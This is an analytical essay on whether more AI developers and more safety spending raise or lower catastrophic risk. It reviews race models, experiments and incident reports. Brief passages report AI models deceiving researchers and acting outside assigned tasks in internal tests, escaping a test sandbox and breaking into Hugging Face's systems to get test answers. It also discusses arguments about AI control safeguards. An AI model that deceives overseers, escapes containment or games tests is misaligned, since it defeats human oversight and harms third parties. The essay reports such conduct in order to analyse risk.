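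The exception is also narrow. At μ = 4, the risk is lowest with three or four teams, at about 3 percent, but it is back above 6 percent with six teams and reaches 34 percent with ten. Real developers also know a lot about one another because they publish test scores and hire each other's staff. Their situation is therefore closer to the last column, where going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk at μ = 4.

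A more basic limitation is that, in the model, a new team adds one more random draw of capability without changing the other teams' capabilities. In reality, a new developer competes with the others for the same engineers and chips.

### When more developers share the same resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance of catastrophe but delay AGI's arrival. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

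A simple example with invented numbers shows why a firm with more competitors has more reason to trade safety for speed. Suppose the industry's total speed is 100 units, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that total. If there are two equal firms, adding one unit of speed raises a firm's chance from 50 to about 50.5 percent. If there are ten, the same unit raises it from 10 to about 10.9 percent, nearly twice the gain. Cutting safety to gain that unit also adds less to the overall chance of catastrophe when there are more firms. If the cut makes the firm's own AGI 3 percentage points more dangerous, it adds 1.5 points to the overall chance when the firm wins half the time, but only 0.3 points when it wins a tenth of the time.

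#### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that firms can expect to benefit from AGI below a critical market size, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the winner can expect 90 − 20 = 70. If more competitors raise the chance to 40 percent, the winner can expect only 60 − 80 = −20, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk without the gain and can expect −80, so it still prefers to win. In an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda likewise argues that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out, so they may as well take part.

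This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why some of them ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita notes that industry-wide rules relieve each firm of the pressure to keep pace, so a firm may want them out of self-interest.

The argument is weaker if one developer's decision to leave the race or slow down changes what the others do. In the same model, when a firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its rivals slow down too, which raises the question of whether developers can hold back together.

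#### When more money makes firms safer

In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. The extra resources also make AGI safer when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but more dangerous if the number is above it.

The likely reason is that a firm choosing its speed compares winning now with letting the race continue. If AGI would be good for the firm on balance, extra resources bring that outcome closer and make continuing the race more valuable, so the firm has less need to rush and can put more into precautions. If AGI would be bad for it on balance, extra resources make continuing the race less valuable by bringing the bad outcome closer. Winning immediately becomes relatively more attractive, so the firm puts more into speed.

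This complicates proposals to limit computing power. A limit would delay AGI whatever the industry's size, but in an industry of two or three firms it might also leave them with too little to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, or whether to count only the three leading developers or the dozen that have published safety frameworks.

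The number of developers doesn't determine the risk by itself. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety ahead of speed could lower the overall danger even though it would add a competitor. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

These results give the direction of each effect but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a calibrated model to estimate the sizes.

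### Does a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

One might expect developers to hold back if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

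Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8, D is 500 and the system is worth 50. The leader can expect 40 − 100 − 10 = −70 and the follower −100, so it is better to deploy. If D is 5,000, the payoffs are −970 and −1,000, but the difference is still 30 and the decision is the same. Tan calls the range of system values for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 500, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 137.5, where the leader's expected payoff turns positive. With D at 5,000, it extends to 1,262.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the system was worth 262.5 if D were 500.

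In this model, unlike the other two, the change from one developer to two is decisive. A developer without rivals would wait until deployment was worthwhile. With even one rival, it would no longer wait, and Tan expects the cancellation to hold for any larger number of rivals.

Matters get worse if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a player puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, it expects leading to reduce the danger as well as win the prize. This adds 50 to the gain from leading when D is 500, and 500 when D is 5,000. The developers who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals then have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Under the same formula, a developer would hold back if it believed its rival was safer, but few executives seem to believe that.

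The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting instead gave both sides time for more safety research, the danger would differ between deploying and waiting, and its size would matter again. In the earlier two-developer game, a developer that switched from care to haste made a catastrophe more likely, so both being careful was an equilibrium if the shared loss was large enough.

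Other models give similar results. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), players choose whether to start racing, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that a rival's acceleration is now the default and no longer something to deter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a common danger, and a high risk rules out perpetual racing. Tan's result is best read as a description of developers who are sure that their own restraint would change nothing.

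### Experiments with people

All these models assume that developers calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The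 chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players who liked gambling would choose Unsafe more often, but neither prediction held. The higher rate in the 10 percent group, which they added later, was barely statistically significant. However, 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in rates was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for such factors.

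The rules of the game partly explain why a maximum setback risk of 90 percent deterred so few people. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, playing Unsafe once brings a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie between two Safe players. Someone who played Unsafe in all nine rounds would gain more steps than needed to win and keep only about 12 points on average.

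The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little more than twice as high after a rival had done so. Some pairs were riskier than others throughout, which could explain some of this apparent copying. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

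The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were *ahead* tended to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

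The experiment offers only limited evidence about how many developers are safe. Every player had exactly one rival, so it didn't test how people behave with more rivals or with none. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas the danger that matters in AI would fall on everyone. A more direct test would vary the number of players and make all of them lose when the winner fails.

### Experiments with language models

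*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) came closer to varying the number of players, but its players were language models. The study ran the two-player game with seven models and compared 60 records of play from each with the human results. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

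The researchers also had two OpenAI models play in groups of three, four and five, for a total of 180 races.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more careless as the group grew. But each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round. The results therefore neither support nor refute the prediction that more competitors increase risk.

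It is also unclear how well models understand the game. When Pham and co-authors tested a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Wording also had a large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A result that depends so heavily on one line of instructions is weak evidence of how companies would behave, though it matters to anyone who plans to let AI agents make such decisions.

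### What developers have done

Evidence about real companies comes mostly from press reports and former employees. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and argues that the firms neglect research on catastrophic risks. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI safe, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tan cites this case as evidence that racing erodes safety. Tan also cites researchers who resigned from leading laboratories that year because they thought release schedules were being put ahead of safety.

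Testing can get shorter without getting worse, because an automated test can do in a day what once took a team weeks. Shorter testing is worse if testers now miss faults that they would have found with more time. Reports of rushed tests suggest that some testers think this is happening, but people who are content with their employer's testing rarely talk to reporters about it.

Even if testing has become worse, rivals are only one possible cause. A company without competitors would still have investors who want revenue and managers who have promised a launch date. Researchers could separate these influences by comparing a company's testing before launches when a rival's release was imminent with its testing before other launches. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The best evidence that rivalry affects the pace of work is what companies say about themselves, as when Anthropic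 told investors that it must use AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals. Such statements don't establish how much testing a company gives up.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

However, OpenAI recently decided not to release a model because of safety concerns. The company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI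 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The decision shows that a leading developer can hold back a finished model in the middle of a race. It is still consistent with the models, in which competition makes restraint rarer because developers lose more by holding back. Without rivals, OpenAI might have set a higher standard or found the faults sooner.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by showing restraint in this case. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The faults would have been bad for business too, since few companies want an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers love but that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

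### When customers and courts reward safety

In the race models, safety work only reduces a developer's chance of being first, but in ordinary markets safety is often part of what customers pay for. A bank that uses an AI agent to handle payments will probably switch suppliers if the agent sends money to the wrong people, and switching is easier when there are several suppliers. For faults like this, more competition could mean more safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that fierce competition should lead to considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but adds that this investment is hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvements.

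Reputation works in a similar way as long as people can see who was at fault. Customers learn about common failures from experience and the press. But they can't tell a developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 1 in 100 chance, because in most years neither will have caused one. The more careful developer therefore gets no extra sales.

Liability could fill some of that gap, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if its customers don't notice the danger. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so removing the danger is worth only $5 billion to it. Even a developer without rivals therefore has too little incentive to prevent harm, and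 a race adds the fear of losing first place.

Tan proposes that developers post money before they deploy a system and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Only the leader would pay, so the penalty wouldn't cancel out when a developer compares leading with following. To make developers wait as long as society would want, the penalty would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each developer, which Tan concedes is impossible if the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller penalty would still help. In the example with a deployment cost of 10 and an 80 percent chance of success, a penalty of 100 for failure would raise the value at which a developer deploys from 12.5 to 37.5.

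## How much of any added safety work would competition cancel?

Developers can respond to safety work in ways that undo part of its benefit. They may develop AI faster because each step has become less dangerous. They may also spend less of their own money on safety because outsiders are already paying for it.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) gives an example of how the first reaction could arise. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases and limited early access to its models so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. If missing safety measures cause delays, better measures will shorten them. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much of the added safety work a faster race would cancel.

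### A race with three uses for computing power

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, three developers each use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which mainly means losing control of AI.

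Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from every later model. A year of this research at the 5 percent share cuts later hazard by about 64 percent. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. With Gan's figures, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

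Developers that arrive early are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prize and everyone's business.

### When does a racing developer stop speeding up?

Suppose a developer considers taking a month longer. If every developer did so, the total hazard over the takeoff period, H, would fall by V. With N identical developers, each contributes 1/N of the hazard, so one developer's delay lowers H by only V/N. That raises the developer's expected payoff by the same proportion, because it is more likely to survive to collect the payoff.

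The delay has two costs. The developer gets its payoff a month later, which reduces the value by the monthly discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. A month's delay cuts its odds against each rival by a proportion κ, which cuts its own chance of winning by a proportion κ(N − 1)/N. Only part of its payoff depends on winning, and if that part is π, the loss is κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer stops speeding up when the benefit of a month's delay equals the cost:

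V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half. With three developers, V is about 8.3 percent a month, so a developer accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower H by at least 0.083. If a common rule set one pace for all, no developer would fall behind a rival, and the industry would take all of the hazard into account. V would then equal r, or 0.25 percent a month. Racing developers therefore require a month's delay to reduce H by 33 times as much as developers under a common rule would.

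In the baseline, V rises with the speed of research, so a higher threshold means a faster race. The common rule that is best for the developers themselves cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. The race is as fast as it is in the baseline only because speed helps to win the prize and each developer counts only a third of the hazard it causes. If speed no longer helped to win the prize but developers still counted only a third of the hazard, the risk would be 12 percent. If they counted all of it but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent.

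The threshold also rises with the number of developers.

| Developers | V at which they stop speeding up | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Risk stops rising at four developers because they put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research. Gan chose κ to make three developers settle on a 50 percent research share, so the row for three developers is an input. The results in the other rows depend heavily on κ. If a head start mattered half as much, three developers would produce a risk of 49 percent, which is less than two developers produce in the table.

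Each new developer in this model brings its own computing power, whereas in the earlier model more firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Gan also divides the same total hazard among the developers, so the whole increase in the table comes from faster racing. If each new developer brought its own hazard instead, total risk would still rise with every developer up to five, the most Gan tested.

### What happens when every developer does more safety work

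Gan next raises the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety. The last column below shows what the risk would be if capability research stayed at 50 percent. Those figures follow from the model's equations but are not in the paper.

| Safety share | Capability research share in the race | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
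| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | about 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | about 46% |

Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. But even without faster racing, giving safety five times as much computing power would leave the risk at 46 percent, mainly because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The speed-up in the last row may be exaggerated because the model leaves out lost revenue. Developers in that row put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for customers.

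Safety research could also become more productive without using more computing power. If it produced knowledge 25 percent faster, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace of development. In the race, however, developers raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. They speed up because a month's delay now removes less danger. In the three cases Gan tested, with productivity 25, 50 and 100 percent higher, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

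On these figures, safety work keeps most of its value despite competition. A donor who wanted to lower the risk by 10 percentage points would have to fund work that would lower it by about 14 or 15 points if nobody reacted.

The results also show a weakness in rules that cover safety alone, including the audits in the White House accord of September 2026. Developers can meet a minimum safety share by taking computing power from customers and then speed up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests setting two minimums, for example 70 percent of computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Developers would also have to publish their safety research, so a company that passed off capability research as safety would give it to its rivals.

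### One developer's restraint, and full publication

If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is about 27 percent of what a rule holding all three to that pace would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained developer's own share of the hazard, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the other two had not reacted.

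A smaller cut, to 10 percent research, lowers the risk to 68 percent, or to 52 percent if all three developers make it. Rivals do not always slow down when one developer does. Near the baseline, a very small cut by one developer has no effect on them. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business, such a cut would make them speed up slightly, so a pledge by one company could lose some of its effect, just as safety work does.

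Publishing all capability research immediately has a much larger effect in the model, because it removes both causes of the race. Nobody can get ahead when every finding reaches everyone at once. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so when a developer weighs an extra month, it now compares the whole industry's hazard with r. Developers therefore slow to the pace the common rule would set.

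Real publication would fall well short of this. Delaying it by a few months would restore part of the head start, and companies could keep their best work private. Foreign developers outside the arrangement could also use the findings. The model also counts only the danger of AI escaping control, not what criminals might do with published methods.

### Who should give up the computing power?

Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one regulated developer, using the same baseline. The regulator wants more safety research but will not let customers lose more than 11.5 percent, or about two months' worth, of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

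If the computing power for added safety work comes only from customers, the developer can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout, which lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. The risk falls to 51 percent if the developer instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reduces that share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, about 15 months into the 18-month period. Early safety work is better because the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all of the later danger, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them.

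Taking the computing power from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard per unit, because safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each new level of capability. But customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its computing power and the company can use it to serve them.

Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the released computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it at once, taking from customers would remove about a third more hazard for the same loss of services. If they could use none of it, taking from capability research would be better. The choice hardly matters under the 11.5 percent limit on losses, where allowing cuts to research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. It matters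 more if the regulator accepts larger losses. With a 69 percent limit, well-timed cuts to customers' computing power alone bring the risk to 30 percent, and cutting research as well brings it to 21 percent, even if customers could use everything released.

The answer also depends on how much a company already spends on research. Gan finds that if research's share is above 64 percent, the company should take computing power from research, however much customers could use, because losing a little of a large share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That points to cutting research, but the 73 percent includes free users and other internal work, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

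A regulator might have to set the safety share before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, not knowing this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk under the 11.5 percent limit, as long as safety work does not also advance capabilities. If it might, the added risk can reach 5.9 points. A regulator would therefore gain more from knowing whether safety work advances capabilities than from knowing how productive it is.

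No rival reacts in this model. If racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the 24-point fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent, the risk would fall by 16 to 18 points and end at 57 to 59 percent. This combination of the two papers is rough, but it suggests that the 51 percent estimate is too low for a developer with competitors.

### How far to trust the numbers

These results can seem more precise than they are, because the main inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. AI Futures Project also guessed that strict regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that guess about regulation as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to estimate how productive safety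 research is, and everything else depends on that estimate.

Gan repeats the main calculations with a baseline risk of 25 percent. A common rule now lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original calculations. Competition for the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent, when averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. In the companion paper, well-timed safety work paid for by customers lowers the risk from 25 to 14 percent.

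The race model cannot match its starting point of a 50 percent research share if the baseline risk is below about 12 percent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Below that risk level, developers would exceed the 50 percent share even if speed did not help them win the prize, because the danger would be too small to outweigh their impatience for the payoff. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those cover all the ways AI might develop, and a rapid takeoff is presumably more dangerous than average.

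The estimate that racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain applies only to the 75 percent baseline, and nobody has tested it against the behaviour of real companies. It is a reason to expect faster racing to cancel some of the gain, but weak evidence of how much.

### When outside money replaces a company's own

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the amount of safety research each developer does as fixed, so it can't show whether developers would cut their own safety spending when outsiders contribute. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, argues that they would.

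According to the post, companies pay for safety work that is good for business until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose a company would employ 100 people to stop its agents from taking harmful actions. If a donor pays for 30 people to do the same work, the company needs only 70. The total is still 100, and the company can spend the savings on capability research. Someone who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway also leaves the total unchanged.

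Displacement can be partial. If a donor gives a company $10 million for safety research and the company moves $6 million of its own from safety to capabilities, displacement is 60 percent, and the world gains $4 million of safety research and $6 million of capability research. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which of the two tests derived from Gooen and Shovelain's model applies. The thresholds below assume that research output is proportional to spending and that the world spends 12 times as much on capabilities as on safety, the lowest of the earlier estimates. Under the lenient test, the gift narrows the gap between safety and danger unless displacement exceeds 92 percent. Under the strict test, with a friendliness ratio of 10, the gift fails once displacement exceeds 9 percent.

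It is plausible that added safety work would be cancelled completely only if the company would otherwise have done the same work to the same standard, since a company that spends nothing on a problem has no spending to cut. The post exempts research that aims to prevent an AI takeover but does little for a company's business, such as ambitious approaches to alignment or methods for verifying a treaty. It also says that people who care about the danger may do a job better than the staff a company would otherwise hire, and may stop the company from covering up faults in ways that leave a model deceptive.

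Outside work could even lead companies to spend more on safety. A free test that reveals a fault gives customers a reason to demand a repair, and a cheaper monitoring method may make more systems worth monitoring. The post leaves out these possibilities, but it does say that ignoring displacement has caused few bad funding decisions so far, possibly because companies had little commercial interest in the relevant work until recently.

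### Looking for displacement in company budgets

Direct evidence would be a company's safety spending falling, or growing more slowly, after outsiders began to pay for similar work. No frontier developer seems to have published the figures needed to check this. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that safety took about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of July, based on staff labelling the work as best they could. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds Anthropic's caveat that this share understates the total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models.

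The figure does suggest there is a lot of company money to displace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year. If 60 percent of that goes to research, as in one estimate for 2025, 6 percent of the research share is about $1.4 billion a year. That is more than the $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving expects to direct this year from its main partner.

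Even so, the money that outsiders save a company is usually too small to speed up its capability research much. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of METR and a similar non-profit, Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and guesses that OpenAI might have to pay $25 million to replace their work. At Anthropic's rate of spending, $25 million pays for about five and a half hours of computing. The main harm from displacement is therefore that the donor's money achieves nothing, and the post also says the boost to capabilities is probably minor.

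Some indirect evidence suggests that outside funding for safety work does not largely displace company spending. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe, and philanthropic funding has also been growing quickly. If outside money mostly replaced company money, we might expect companies to do a shrinking share of the work. But growing concern about AI could have increased both, and companies might have spent even more without philanthropic funding.

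A better test would compare different kinds of safety work. If non-profits expanded their tests for hacking ability but not their tests for deception, researchers could check whether companies cut back on hacking tests alone. The researchers would need companies' spending or staff numbers by topic over several years. Until companies publish these figures, a donor can at least ask whether a company already does the proposed work or plans to within a few months.

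### Does preventing small incidents delay regulation?

The Forum post also argues that safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible incidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, which leads to more safety work and so to fewer incidents. As incidents become rarer, awareness fades and effort falls. Safety work that prevents visible incidents may therefore do little good in the long run, because it also removes the pressure for more of it.

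The main example is from July 2026, when, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, several OpenAI models escaped from the closed system in which they were being tested and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. The post says that companies have since had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. *AI #179 Part 2* reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that Lieu cited the incident. The bill may not pass, but the case supports the claim that incidents attract attention that reports and forecasts do not.

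The post concludes from this that preventing warning signs could be slightly harmful while AI is still too weak to take over the world. In its view, it would be better if companies did not use "AI control" during that phase, meaning safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. These safeguards should be in place once AI could take over without them. The post also suggests keeping some control research secret until then.

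A calculation with invented numbers shows both the appeal of this idea and its main weakness. Suppose better safeguards would prevent an incident that kills 100 people, but the incident would have a 1 percent chance of leading to regulation that lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that chance would save 80,000 lives on average, far more than the 100 lost. But weaker safeguards also make a much larger disaster more likely. If they raised the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000, that would cause 80,000 deaths on average and cancel the whole benefit.

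Nobody can estimate the danger of weaker safeguards that precisely. The plan also requires knowing when AI will become able to take over, and the post's author admits to not knowing this and says it could be soon. An incident might also lead to the wrong law, such as one that covers hacking but ignores loss of control. Meanwhile, people would certainly be harmed, without having agreed to it, for a benefit that might never come. Serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are also happening without anyone holding back safeguards.

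A safer response is to make near misses public. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that OpenAI may have disclosed the incident partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. It calls for mandatory reporting of large incidents, logs of what untested models do, and outside auditors to watch how companies use models internally. If companies have to report attacks that their safeguards stop, the public is warned without being harmed. A blocked attack would probably cause less alarm than a successful one, but a steady record of blocked attacks could still persuade regulators.

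The thermostat argument is stronger against safety work that hides a problem without solving it. If training teaches a model to behave well only when people are watching, visible incidents become rarer while the danger remains, and companies and governments may relax. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes this "false sense of security" among the ways safety work could backfire. Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60 percent, though with little confidence in the figure. Funders can reduce this danger by paying for tests for hidden faults as well as training that removes visible ones.

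The post recommends paying for political advocacy, so that people with workable proposals are ready when an incident gets attention. Competition could cancel some of that work too, because technology companies would probably spend more on lobbying in response. The author answers that this would at least cost the companies money, and that the public distrusts them.

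## What can one reckless or malicious developer undo?

Safety research protects people only where a developer applies it. A test for deceptive models may work well at the company that invented it, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a rival that never runs it. If most of the danger comes from a developer who ignores safety research, most of it could remain even if competition cancelled none of the research's benefit.

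Suppose that five developers build advanced AI. Four are careful and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the fifth has a 20 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 percent.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| The four careful developers remove all their risk | 20.0% |
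| The fifth developer halves its risk | 13.5% |
| A new method halves risk, and only the careful four use it | 21.6% |
| A new method halves risk, and all five use it | 11.8% |

The last two rows describe the same piece of research. It removes 11 percentage points of risk if everyone uses it, and less than 2 if the fifth developer doesn't.

In this example, every developer has its own chance to cause a catastrophe. If instead the developers are in a race where only the winner's AI matters, and all five are equally likely to win, the total risk is only 4.8 percent, but reducing the fifth developer's risk is still the priority. Removing all risk from the four careful developers lowers the total to 4 percent, while halving the fifth's risk lowers it to 2.8 percent.

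A careful developer can make its own AI perfectly safe and still do net harm. Suppose one of the four removes its 1 percent risk, but its capability research helps the fifth developer and raises that developer's risk from 20 to 22 percent. The total risk then rises from 23.2 to 24.3 percent.

### Total, best and weakest effort

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of such a good doesn't always depend on the sum of contributions, since sometimes only the largest or the smallest counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. If the builders share the work on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If an enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, the city's safety depends on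 the least diligent builder. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on the best builder.

Safety work includes all three. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) gives standards for assessing AI as an example of total effort, and breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) as an example of best effort. Basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or uses AI depends on the weakest effort. Other kinds of work fit the same scheme:

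| Safety work | Effort that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing an alignment method | Best | One success is enough if others can copy it |
| Searching widely used models for faults | Total | More testers find more faults |
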